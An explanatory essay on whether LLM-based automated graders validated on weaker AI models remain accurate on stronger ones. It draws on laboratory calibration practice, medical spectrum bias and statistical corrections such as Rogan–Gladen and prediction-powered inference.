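# Does an automated grader validated on weaker AI models stay accurate on stronger ones?

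## What a grader's calibrated range is

An automated grader is a program that scores an AI model's output. Usually it is itself a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its prompt contains the question, the answer to score and the standard to apply. Developers use graders because much of what they now ask models to produce (essays, medical advice, long mathematical arguments) has no answer key that a simple program could check answers against, and because marking by human experts is slow and expensive. Researchers mostly call these programs "judges" or "verifiers".

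Graders make mistakes, so careful developers compare a grader's verdicts with those of people who know the subject. They can compare verdicts only on outputs that exist at the time, and the kinds of questions and outputs they use form the grader's calibrated range. Models improve quickly, so a year later the same grader may be scoring systems much more capable than any used in the comparison, and applying the old accuracy figure to them means extrapolating beyond the calibrated range.

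### How developers check a grader

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes how evaluators usually validate a grader. They collect outputs from the model they want to study, have several people rate each one, and merge those ratings into a single reference label per output. The grader then rates the same outputs, and the evaluators report how often its verdict matches the label. This procedure assumes that each output has one right rating, which is often false for properties such as toxicity or helpfulness. When Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models grade online comments for toxicity, the grader picked by the usual procedure performed 34% worse than the one picked by a method that allows for several reasonable ratings.

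The best-known validation is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions and collected answers from six models, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training as an assistant. GPT-4 and 58 human labelers, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures for the first part of each question were 66% and 63%.

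In that study, agreement between GPT-4 and the humans ranged from 70% for pairs of models of similar quality to nearly 100% for pairs far apart in quality. The 85% figure therefore depends on the six models compared as well as on GPT-4.

Later papers have repeated the "above 80%" figure without the detail. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (November 2026), on answering questions about meetings, cites it as a reason to treat language models as reasonably reliable stand-ins for human evaluators. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), on an AI dental hygiene coach, repeats it too, but warns that agreement varies with the task and the raters' expertise. Research that tests graders also relies on the old outputs. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 graders, some only weeks old at the time, on several benchmarks. One was the 2023 set of human labels,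 which measures how well a new grader marks old chatbots.

### Agreement, kappa, sensitivity, specificity and J

Suppose experts have labelled 200 outputs, 100 correct and 100 wrong, and a grader passes or fails each one.

| | Correct (experts) | Wrong (experts) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Grader fails | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Agreement is the share of outputs on which grader and experts give the same verdict: (90 + 80) / 200, or 85%.

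Some of the 85% agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement two raters would reach if each kept its overall pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. The experts call 50% of the outputs correct and the grader passes 55%, so chance agreement is 0.50 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.50. Kappa is the observed agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

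Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that the grader passes, here 0.90. Specificity is the share of wrong outputs that it fails, here 0.80. Youden's J is their sum minus one, here 0.70. A J of zero means that the grader passes wrong outputs at the same rate as correct ones, so its verdict gives no information about whether an output is correct.

Kappa and J coincide in this table only because half the outputs are correct. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that agreement and kappa both change with the mix of correct and wrong outputs, even when the grader's accuracy on each kind stays the same. Sensitivity and specificity are each measured on only one kind, so the mix alone does not change them. The choice of measure can change which grader is chosen. Collot and colleagues compared two graders on 1,000 labelled outputs, of which 8.3% broke a safety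 rule. The first grader agreed with the labels more often, 90% of the time against 85%, but it caught only 57% of the violations, while the second caught 76%. By J, the second is better, at 0.61 against 0.49.

J also shows how much a grader shrinks the difference between two models' pass rates. If the grader has the same error rates on both models, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by J, so when J is 0.70, a real gap of ten points appears as seven. Equal error rates are hard to assume when one of the models is new.

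Real validations often look much like the table. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behavior in AI systems, six annotators labelled 30 responses each. They agreed with the grader 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71) and with one another 88.9% of the time (0.76). For *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts labelled 135 outputs on three scales. The grader's kappa against their combined labels fell between 0.77 and 0.84, inside the range the experts reached with one another, and the paper takes this as support for grading the whole benchmark automatically. That is sound reasoning for outputs like the 135. (Norman and colleagues pair "85% agreement" with a kappa of about 0.48 on the 2023 chatbot labels. Their agreement figure leaves out ties, so the pairing does not apply to a pass/fail table.)

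A grader can also agree closely with human labels while giving every response the same verdict. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) took the uncommon step of rechecking its grader on newer models, five in all, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. When judging whether a response described its own method faithfully, the grader matched the human label in 102 of 105 cases (97%). It had called every response faithful, including the only three that were inaccurate, so its specificity, kappa and J were all zero.

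### Two meanings of "calibration"

The term "calibrated range" borrows from the science of measurement, where calibrating an instrument means comparing it with a standard. The third edition of the International Vocabulary of Metrology describes calibration in two steps. The first establishes how the instrument's readings relate to known values, and the second uses that relation to turn later readings into results. For a grader, the expert labels serve as the standard, and the measured sensitivity and specificity describe how the grader's verdicts relate to those labels.

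A bare pass or fail may not count as a "measurement" under the third edition, which reserves the term for properties that have a magnitude. ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), a draft fourth edition, adds an entry for "examination calibration" to cover properties without a magnitude.

The same vocabulary distinguishes calibration from adjustment. Developers typically adjust a grader by rewording its prompt until its grades better match human labels, so its agreement with those labels overstates how well it grades. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used 540 hand-labelled outputs to tune its grading prompt and kept another 108 aside. It measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalizes near misses less than large ones. DeepSeek, the model used to tune the prompt, scored 0.555 on the first set and 0.350 on the second, while another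 model, Kimi, stayed at 0.71. Both sets had the same balance of source models and languages, so a change in the graded models doesn't explain DeepSeek's drop.

In machine learning, "calibrated" more often describes stated confidence. A forecaster is calibrated in this sense if it rains on 80% of the days for which she gives an 80% chance of rain. This sense applies to graders that output a probability, and Collot and colleagues mention it for that case. A grader that outputs only pass or fail has no stated confidence, but anyone with expert labels can still compare its grades with them.

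### What can change after validation

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) splits a grader's input into two parts. The question distribution, *Q*, covers subject matter and difficulty, so school arithmetic is one distribution and olympiad problems are another. The response distribution, *R*, covers the traits of the answering models, including their style, ability and the quirks of their model family. A grader that compares two answers receives one question drawn from *Q* and two responses drawn from *R*.

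The split shows why a fixed benchmark offers less protection than it seems to. A leaderboard can keep the same questions, grader and prompt for years, but *R* will still shift each time someone submits a new model.

Questions also change, because models outgrow them. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the old format for reasoning tests as text-only problems with easily graded answers that human experts can solve in hours. It calls this format obsolete and proposes giving up at least one of those features, which include easy grading. Some of the replacements will therefore be harder to grade by design.

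The grader can change too, when a developer swaps in a newer or cheaper model. Zheng and colleagues expected this to shift absolute scores more than head-to-head results, and *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) supports this. It had a Qwen model and a Google Gemini model grade the same 2,070 runs. Their scores correlated strongly on both graded scales, but Gemini's average was higher on one and 0.134 points lower on the other, a five-point scale. A shift like that mostly preserves rankings, but it may change which runs meet a fixed pass mark.

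The remaining change, and the one of most concern here, is in the graded model. Its effect depends partly on which grader is used. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models each checked wrong answers that all six had given to medical image questions, without being told which model had written each answer. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors. After adjusting for each checker's general leniency and how deceptive each writer's errors were, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when checker and writer were the same model. A single accuracy figure for a grader doesn't show this effect if it is reported without naming the models whose outputs were graded.

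### How a stronger model's outputs may differ

The most obvious difference is that stronger models make fewer errors. A grader's specificity is therefore hard to measure, because a random sample of outputs contains few wrong ones. Three inaccurate responses in 105 were enough to show that one grader passed everything, but too few to show whether a better grader catches 60% of errors or 90%.

The errors that stronger models still make may be subtler. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that surface-level mistakes, such as a solution that contradicts itself, become rarer as models get stronger. In the examples they read closely, a strong model would make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it to a wrong answer. Graders caught a smaller share of wrong answers from stronger models than from weaker ones.

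The original worry about longer answers, that graders prefer them for their length, is more doubtful. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with reworded copies of the answers' own lists, and two of the three graders each preferred the padded version 91% of the time (GPT-4 did so 9% of the time). In 2026, Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 graders. But both studies used chat answers. A forty-page proof or a large software change is long because it has more steps, and a grader can miss an error in any of them.

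Unfamiliar methods could also lead the grader to fail good work. Zhou and colleagues noticed that graders tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the one they are grading. On hard problems, the grader's own solution contained a mistake in 39% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer. A model that can solve problems the grader cannot is exposed to this error, presumably more so if it uses a method the grader would not have tried.

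Better outputs may well also be easier to grade, because a capable model tends to lay out its steps and state its answer plainly. Zhou and colleagues found that graders recognized correct answers more reliably when they came from stronger models, with sensitivity approaching 1.0. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, adds some support. Three leading models checked their own solutions step by step, and the share of steps they judged accurately was consistently higher than the share they had got right. That margin matters because a checker that approved every step would score exactly the share that were right. The result suggests that a grader need not be as capable as the model it grades.

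Sensitivity can rise while specificity falls, and overall agreement could then rise or fall. Anyone using a grader on models newer than the ones it was checked on therefore needs to find out whether its accuracy carries over, how they would notice if it did not, and when they must check again.

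## How measuring instruments are calibrated over a range

Chemists and engineers have long had to decide how to handle a sample whose value falls outside the range over which they checked their instrument. Their written rules start from a vocabulary that the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a group of eight international organizations, maintains for all of measurement science.

### Stating a range

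JCGM defines a measuring interval as the set of values that an instrument can measure with a specified uncertainty under defined conditions. For example, a kitchen scale might weigh anything between 5 grams and 5 kilograms to within 2 grams.

The conditions of use matter as well as the interval. "Rated operating conditions" is JCGM's term for the conditions that must hold for an instrument to perform as designed. They generally include limits on the quantity being measured and on any "influence quantity", which affects the relation between the reading and the result without changing the quantity being measured. One example in OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012) is the temperature of a micrometer, a tool for measuring small lengths. A warm micrometer can give a different reading for the same rod, so its temperature can put it outside its rated conditions even when the rod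 is of ordinary size.

Validation is also specific to a particular use. In another of OIML's examples, a laboratory that ordinarily measures nitrogen in water validates the same procedure for human serum. ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to validate even a standard method if it uses the method outside its intended scope, and to keep a statement of the method's fitness for the intended use.

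The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes technical rules for medicines. Its guideline Q2(R2) (ICH, 2023) defines a procedure's range as the interval between the lowest and highest results at which its response, accuracy and precision are suitable. For a test of how much drug a product contains, the range is typically 80% to 120% of the declared content. To check that the response is a straight line, ICH recommends using at least five concentrations spread across the range.

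The rules for measuring drugs in blood are stricter. ICH's *Bioanalytical Method Validation and Study Sample Analysis* (2022) has laboratories prepare calibration standards by adding known amounts of the drug to the same kind of fluid as the study samples. The standards must cover at least six concentrations, the highest of which is the upper limit of quantification. In the most common type of method, at least three quarters of the standards must read within 15% of their known value (20% for the lowest). Each run has its own standards. If the highest one fails, the next highest becomes the upper limit for that run, and the laboratory has to reanalyze any samples above that limit.

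### Reading a value from a straight line

Suppose a laboratory has five standards, with concentrations of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 units. It records the signal from each and fits a straight line, signal = a + b × concentration. When an unknown sample gives a signal y₀, the laboratory reads its concentration from the line as x₀ = (y₀ − a) / b.

For a single reading, the standard error of that concentration is approximately

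SE(x₀) = (s / |b|) × √[1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

Here s is the scatter of the standards' signals around the line, n is the number of standards, xᵢ are their concentrations and x̄ is the mean concentration. The 1 under the square root comes from noise in the new reading, and 1/n comes from uncertainty about the height of the line at x̄. The last term comes from uncertainty about the slope. It grows with distance from x̄ because a small error in the slope shifts the line more at points farther from x̄.

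In the example, the mean is 4 and the sum of squares is 40. The square-root factor is √1.2, or about 1.10, at a concentration of 4, and √(1.2 + 144/40), or about 2.19, at 16. If the slope is 10 and the scatter is 2, then s / |b| is 0.2 and the standard errors are as follows.

| Concentration read from the line | Square-root factor | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (center of the standards) | 1.10 | 0.22 |
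| 8 (highest standard) | 1.26 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 2.19 | 0.44 |

The formula assumes that the line stays straight above 8. Under that assumption, a reading at twice the highest standard has only double the standard error of one at the center, but the laboratory has no standard above 8 to test the assumption.

Suppose the line passes through zero and the detector begins to saturate above 8, so that a sample with a concentration of 16 gives a signal of 110 instead of 160. The laboratory would report a concentration of 11, with a standard error of 0.31. The actual error would be 5 units, about sixteen times the standard error, even though all five standards would still fit the line.

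Adding more standards between 0 and 8 would shrink the standard error but would not fix this problem. Similarly, a developer who collects more expert labels on old models' outputs gets a more precise estimate of the grader's accuracy on old models. ICH allows a laboratory to extrapolate, with justification, when it cannot make material for the full range, such as a sample of 100% purity.

### What laboratories do above the upper limit

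The usual remedy is to dilute the sample with blank fluid until its concentration falls within the range, measure it, and multiply the result by the dilution factor. In the example, a fourfold dilution brings a sample at 16 down to 4, where the standard error is 0.22. Multiplying by four gives a standard error of 0.88, before any error in the dilution itself. Dilution therefore looks less precise than extrapolation, which would have given 0.44, but its result depends only on the part of the line the laboratory has tested.

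Laboratories must also test the dilution. ICH requires them to prepare samples of known concentration above the upper limit, dilute them, and measure at least five replicates for each dilution factor. For the same common type of method, the average must be within 15% of the known value, and the laboratory may later use only dilution factors within the range it tested.

If many samples exceed the limit, ICH prefers that the laboratory extend the standards where possible and partly revalidate the method. If samples unexpectedly cluster at one end of the range, ICH also requires the laboratory to stop and either narrow the range or change its quality-control samples, which are samples of known concentration measured alongside the unknown ones. At least two of the control concentrations must fall within the range found in the unknown samples.

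A laboratory may instead switch to an instrument with a higher range. To combine results from two methods, it must first measure the same controls with both, along with at least 30 study samples if it has them. Without switching, the laboratory can report only that the concentration is "above 8". It can then rank the sample above any within the range, but not against another sample reported as "above 8".

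These remedies work only if the laboratory notices that a sample is out of range. This is usually easy, because the sample gives a higher signal than the top standard. The exception is the "hook effect" in tests that capture the drug with antibodies or similar molecules. A very high concentration can suppress the signal, so a sample far above the range may appear to be within it. ICH therefore has laboratories measure a highly concentrated known sample undiluted, to see whether the signal drops.

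### How well this fits graders

A grader's output gives no such warning. A pass looks the same whether the answer resembles those in the validation set or is far beyond them, and a score on a ten-point scale never exceeds ten. Graders can also show something like the hook effect. If a grader makes a mistake in its own solution and therefore rejects a correct answer, the result looks the same as it would for poor work.

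Quality also lacks the kind of scale that the extrapolation formula requires. The draft fourth edition of ISO's metrology vocabulary describes "ordinal" properties, which people can rank but which have no defined differences or ratios. Ratings of essays or advice are arguably ordinal. A developer may know that a new model's answers are better than any in the validation set but have no meaningful distance to put into the formula. Even the order may be unclear when one answer is more accurate and another is easier to follow.

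The idea of a measuring interval fits pass/fail verdicts even less well if correct and wrong are treated as unordered categories. The draft's new chapter on properties of this kind has no entry for a measuring interval, which makes sense because unordered categories have no upper end.

The concept of rated operating conditions applies better to graders. An answer's length, style, language and model family can act as influence quantities, changing the verdict without changing whether the answer is right. A new model may alter several of these even if its answers are no better. Similarly, ICH's rules require at least a partial validation when a blood laboratory switches from plasma to serum, even if the drug concentrations stay the same. For a grader, the equivalent of a stated range would be a list of the question types, answer lengths and model families on which developers had validated it.

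The problem may be less serious than the comparison with concentration suggests, because many of a new model's outputs may resemble those already in the validation set, only in different proportions. Weak models sometimes write excellent answers, and a strong model's answer to an easy question may be much like a weak one's. This is closer to ICH's case of samples clustering at one end of the range than to samples above the limit. The remedy is to add labelled examples of the kind the new model mostly produces, though this will not help with errors or methods that no earlier model produced.

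Stronger answers are harder to deal with than stronger drug samples, partly because a chemist can make a stronger standard by weighing out more of the drug, while nobody can produce a better proof that way. Chemists also know that the response of some antibody tests follows an S-shaped curve, and they have standard equations for it, but no comparable theory predicts how a grader's accuracy changes as answers improve. It might decline slowly, or drop all at once when models adopt a method that the grader cannot follow.

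### Whether splitting an output into steps works like dilution

A grader that cannot reliably judge a forty-page proof may still be able to judge each line. Splitting the proof into lines brings each one within the grader's range, much as diluting a sample brings its concentration within an instrument's range. The verdicts on the lines must then be combined into one for the whole proof.

Dilution works because the drug spreads evenly through the mixture, so the laboratory can multiply the measured concentration by the known dilution factor. An error in a proof, however, is in one place, so the grader has to check every piece. If the error is an omission, such as an overlooked case, a grader that sees only one step at a time could approve every step.

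Combining the verdicts on each step also compounds the grader's mistakes. Suppose it passes 99% of correct steps, its mistakes are independent, and a proof fails if any step fails. A correct proof of 10 steps then passes about 90% of the time, but a correct proof of 40 steps passes only about 67% of the time. A model that solves harder problems with longer proofs would lose marks just for their length. Dilution doesn't have this problem, because multiplying the result back up leaves the percentage error from the reading unchanged.

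The comparison is therefore fair only where correct parts guarantee a correct whole. This is true of proofs in a formal language, where a computer can check each inference, and of much routine calculation. It is not true of an essay or a business plan, which can be poor even if every paragraph is sound.

Where splitting does make sense, developers can test it the way laboratories test dilution. They would split long outputs whose overall verdict they know, grade the parts, combine the results, and rely on the method only up to the lengths tested. They could get such outputs by planting errors in correct solutions, much as laboratories add a known amount of drug to blank blood, but planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. ICH similarly recognizes that real patients' samples can behave differently from prepared ones, so it has laboratories measure some of the real samples twice,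 including at least 10% of the first 1,000. Repeating a measurement can show that a result is unstable, but two matching results may both be wrong.

### Metrology in AI evaluation

In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) argued early on that benchmarks should be treated as measuring instruments. They noted that researchers often report that one system beats another on a dataset without reporting whether the dataset can detect so small a difference. Their main example was a set of 353 word pairs, in which 13 to 16 people rated each pair's similarity from 0 to 10. In their framework, any change to the measurement procedure, such as new guidelines for raters, creates a new instrument. By that rule, rewording a grader's prompt also creates a new instrument, which needs its own validation.

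Few evaluators have followed this advice. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) called for a separate discipline of "model metrology" because efforts to improve benchmarks had mostly reacted to flawed work instead of establishing good practice in advance. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) described current measurements of AI risk as generally lacking standardization, repeatability and precision. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed safety benchmarks and found that few attempt "traceable" calibration, which links results to an accepted reference through a documented chain of comparisons. It names one exception, MEDFAIR, which ties fairness scores to established measures of clinical performance.

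Some researchers doubt that metrology is the right framework. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests it for physical signals from computer hardware, but argues that behavior such as scheming may have more in common with psychometrics, the measurement of people's abilities and attitudes. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a psychometric method. Before comparing a grader with humans, it checks whether the grader's ratings stay consistent when the prompt changes, and how much of their variation reflects real differences in quality. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also rejects a single accuracy score, and measures accuracy, resistance to bias, and how independent different graders' errors are.

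The objection to treating quality like a concentration is a good one, but psychometrics doesn't remove the problem of extrapolation. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* itself calls for methods that keep measurements comparable across AI systems. The consistency checks need no human labels, so developers could repeat them on each new model, but a grader that was consistently wrong could pass them.

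Other researchers have used a calibration line to correct automated grader scores. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found good support for a straight-line correction from grader scores to human scores in retail conversations, where the correlation exceeded 0.9 for both graders tested. It recommends setting the correction separately for each domain and each quality scored. As with the five standards, a high correlation within the range is little evidence about scores outside it.

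Landesberg and Narayan (2025) describe the closest counterpart to reporting "above range" in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They use a small labelled sample of one model's answers to fit a curve that converts a grader's scores into estimates of the reference labels. For each new model, they label another small sample and test whether the converted scores are right on average. If the test fails, they refit the curve or report no absolute score for that model.

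They tried this on 4,961 chatbot prompts. The curve carried over to a near copy of the original model, to a "premium" model and to a version with a different prompt. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful model, whose converted scores were 0.31 too high on average. The result for the premium model is encouraging, but the reference labels came from GPT-5, not people. The test also checks only the average, so wrongly high and wrongly low scores can cancel out. That may be acceptable for a model's overall score, but it leaves individual grades unchecked. The curve failed only for a model that was bad by design, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would catch a grader's errors on answers better than those used to fit the curve.

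## Reusing a grader's measured error rates on a new model

Landesberg and Narayan label a fresh sample of every new model's answers, which takes expert time. A less time-consuming method is to measure a grader's sensitivity and specificity once and use them to correct the pass rate of every later model. This correction dates from 1978 and works if the grader makes errors at the same rates on the new model's outputs as on the old one's.

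### The pass rate a grader reports

Let θ be the true share of a model's outputs that are correct. A grader passes most of the correct outputs and, by mistake, some of the wrong ones. Its pass rate p is the sum of the two:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

For the model in the 200-output table, this gives 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.55, or 110 passes, so the raw pass rate is five points too high. If the grader has the same error rates on a stronger model that is right 90% of the time, the raw pass rate is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.83, which is seven points too low. The raw pass rates therefore show a gain of 28 points instead of the real 40.

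*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that any imperfect grader whose J is above zero compresses scores in this way. In its example, the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so the raw pass rate is too high for models that are right less than 75% of the time and too low for models that are right more often.

Grouping the terms in θ gives p = J × θ + (1 − specificity), and solving for θ gives the correction:

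θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

For the stronger model, the formula gives (0.83 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.90, which is the true figure. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who used it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for graders, assuming that J is not zero, because when J is zero the verdicts carry no information about θ.

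Dividing by J also magnifies sampling error. Lee and colleagues give the approximate standard error of the corrected figure as

SE(θ) = (1/J) × √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁]

Here Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of new outputs the grader marks, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct outputs in the labelled set. With 100 of each, as in the table, the standard error for the stronger model is still about 0.04 even if n is unlimited, because marking more outputs doesn't improve the developer's estimates of the grader's error rates. Like the formula for the chemist's straight line, this one covers only chance variation. It assumes that the old error rates still apply.

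### The condition for reuse

Lee and colleagues state that reusing the error rates requires the probability of each verdict, given the true label, to be the same for the new outputs as for the labelled ones. The share of correct outputs can change. But the grader's pass rate on correct outputs must not depend on which model wrote them, and the same holds for its pass rate on wrong outputs.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction in a simulation where 50% of the new outputs were correct and the share correct in the labelled set ranged from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, while three other ways of using the labelled set gave wrong estimates whenever the two shares differed. But the simulation held the grader's error rates fixed, so it could not test whether a real grader's error rates stay the same on new outputs. They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website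 where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers, but they drew the labelled and test pairs at random from the same pool, so no new model was involved.

Lee and colleagues defend the condition on the grounds that developers normally use the same grader and prompt on both sets of outputs. That keeps the grader constant, but the distribution of responses can still change. They acknowledge that length, style or type of prompt might affect verdicts differently in the two sets, and suggest measuring error rates separately for, say, short and long answers and correcting each group with its own rates. This works only if the developer knows which trait matters and the labelled set contains enough examples of it. If a new model writes answers far longer than any in that set, the developer has no measured error rates for them.

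### What agreement and kappa show on a stronger model

A developer might check the grader again on 200 outputs from the stronger model. The table below compares the original validation with two possible results, one in which the grader's error rates have stayed the same and one in which its specificity has fallen from 0.80 to 0.50.

| | Original model | Stronger model, specificity 0.80 | Stronger model, specificity 0.50 |
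|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs passed | 90 of 100 | 162 of 180 | 162 of 180 |
| Wrong outputs failed | 80 of 100 | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Agreement | 85% | 89% | 86% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| J | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| True share correct | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Raw pass rate | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Corrected with the original rates | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

In the last column, the grader misses half of the wrong outputs, up from a fifth, yet agreement rises from 85% to 86%. Only a tenth of the outputs are now wrong, so missing half of them has little effect on overall agreement.

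Kappa fell from 0.70 to 0.34, but it would have fallen to 0.53 even if the grader had not changed, because two raters who both pass most outputs will often agree by chance. A developer who sees only the agreement or only the kappa therefore cannot tell whether the grader got worse. The separate rates show that it did, although the new specificity is based on just 20 wrong outputs. The 95% interval for 10 out of 20 runs from about 0.30 to 0.70, which is good evidence of a decline but too wide to show its size precisely.

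The correction with the old rates gives 0.94 instead of 0.90, which reduces the model's apparent error rate from 10% to under 6%. If sensitivity had also risen to 1.00, the raw pass rate would have been 0.95 and the corrected figure 1.07, which is impossible for a share.

### The precedent from medical tests

Reusing a grader's measured error rates on a new model assumes that those rates don't depend on the model. A similar assumption has been made in medicine about diagnostic tests. According to *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, Ledley and Lusted, two early theorists of diagnosis, assumed that sensitivity and specificity depend on the disease and not on the population tested.

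In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein reviewed a series of studies to find out why many diagnostic tests had looked promising at first but proved worthless. They identified two causes. Some researchers had tried the test on too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, and others had not kept the reading of the test separate from the diagnosis used to check it. The second problem could also affect the validation of a grader if experts saw its verdict before giving their own.

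The effect of the range of patients on a test's accuracy became known as "spectrum bias" or the "spectrum effect". Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain how it arises in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, as when a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L or more counts as diabetes. Every measurement has some error, which is most likely to misclassify people close to the cut-off. The same test will therefore have different sensitivity and specificity in two populations if one has more borderline cases.

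One simulation moved the whole population along the scale while keeping the cut-off fixed. Sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30%. As the disease became more common, sensitivity rose and specificity fell.

The same explanation is plausible for stronger models, with "correct" in place of "diseased." If a stronger model's answers are better across the board, more of its correct answers are clearly correct, and more of its wrong ones are near misses. The grader's sensitivity would then rise and its specificity would fall, as Zhou and colleagues found. The analogy fits less well when a problem has a single right number, because the answer can't be borderline, though the reasoning behind it can still be more or less convincing.

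Knowing how often the new model is right would not be enough to predict how the grader's error rates would change. In the same simulation, a test had 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity when a fifth of the population was ill. In a second simulation, a fifth of the population was again ill, but the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, and the test had 98% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

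Usher-Smith and colleagues give an invented example of a test for bacterial infection. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 97% in a study that compares hospital patients known to be infected with patients from an orthopedic clinic. In the general population, they are 72% and 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients have the infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first figures and 50% by the second. A validation set that mixes excellent answers with terrible ones would overstate a grader's accuracy in the same way.

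The effect doesn't always appear, or isn't always large enough to detect. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses that found a statistically significant link between prevalence and accuracy in about a third of them. The medical evidence is therefore good reason to check whether a grader meets the condition for reuse, but it doesn't show that every grader will fail to meet it.

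### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, does not need the condition because it uses expert labels for some of the new model's outputs. The grader marks all of the outputs, and experts label a small random sample of them. The developer subtracts the grader's pass rate on the sample from the experts' pass rate on it, then adds the difference to the grader's pass rate on all the outputs.

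In the case where the grader's specificity on the stronger model is 0.50, the grader passes 86% of outputs and the experts would pass 90%. The method therefore adds 4 percentage points and estimates 90%, apart from sampling error. It doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity, so a change in either doesn't bias the result.

This method would give a wrong estimate if the labels came from the original model. On that model, the grader's pass rate was 0.05 above the true rate, so the method would subtract 0.05 from the grader's pass rate on the new model. Even if the grader's error rates hadn't changed, the estimate would be 0.83 − 0.05 = 0.78, which is 12 points below the true rate of 0.90. The average difference between the grader's pass rate and the true rate depends on the mix of right and wrong outputs as well as on the grader, and that mix changes from model to model.

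A refined version, PPI++, chooses how much weight to give the grader:

θ = (average expert label) + λ × (pass rate on all outputs − pass rate on the labelled sample)

When the grader marks many more outputs than the experts do, the best weight is close to λ = θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)]. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate becomes the plain average of the expert labels. A useless grader therefore saves no labelling but doesn't make the estimate worse. A good grader can considerably reduce the number of expert labels needed, but provably by no more than a factor of two when the graded model is more accurate than the grader.

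Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, works out what happens if a developer uses PPI++ with an old model's labels to evaluate a new model. If the grader's error rates are the same for both models, the only weight that gives the right answer on average is λ = 1/J. In the running example, this weight gives 0.50 + (0.83 − 0.55) / 0.70 = 0.90, exactly the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Reusing old labels in PPI++ therefore still requires equal error rates and division by J.

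Newer methods get more out of each label, but they still need new labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the grader's error rates together, restricting the error rates to a plausible range calculated from the labelled sample. This lowered mean squared error by up to about 9% against comparable methods, and a version that handles outputs separately according to the grader's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%. Both versions assume that the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same model. The framework also allows limits from outside sources, so a developer could enter a wide range around the old error rates. If the range were too narrow to include the true rates, the result would be biased.

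### Comparing two models with one set of labels

Fiedler studied what happens when the condition fails. If a developer corrects a new model's pass rate with an old model's error rates, the resulting error is

error = [θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / J

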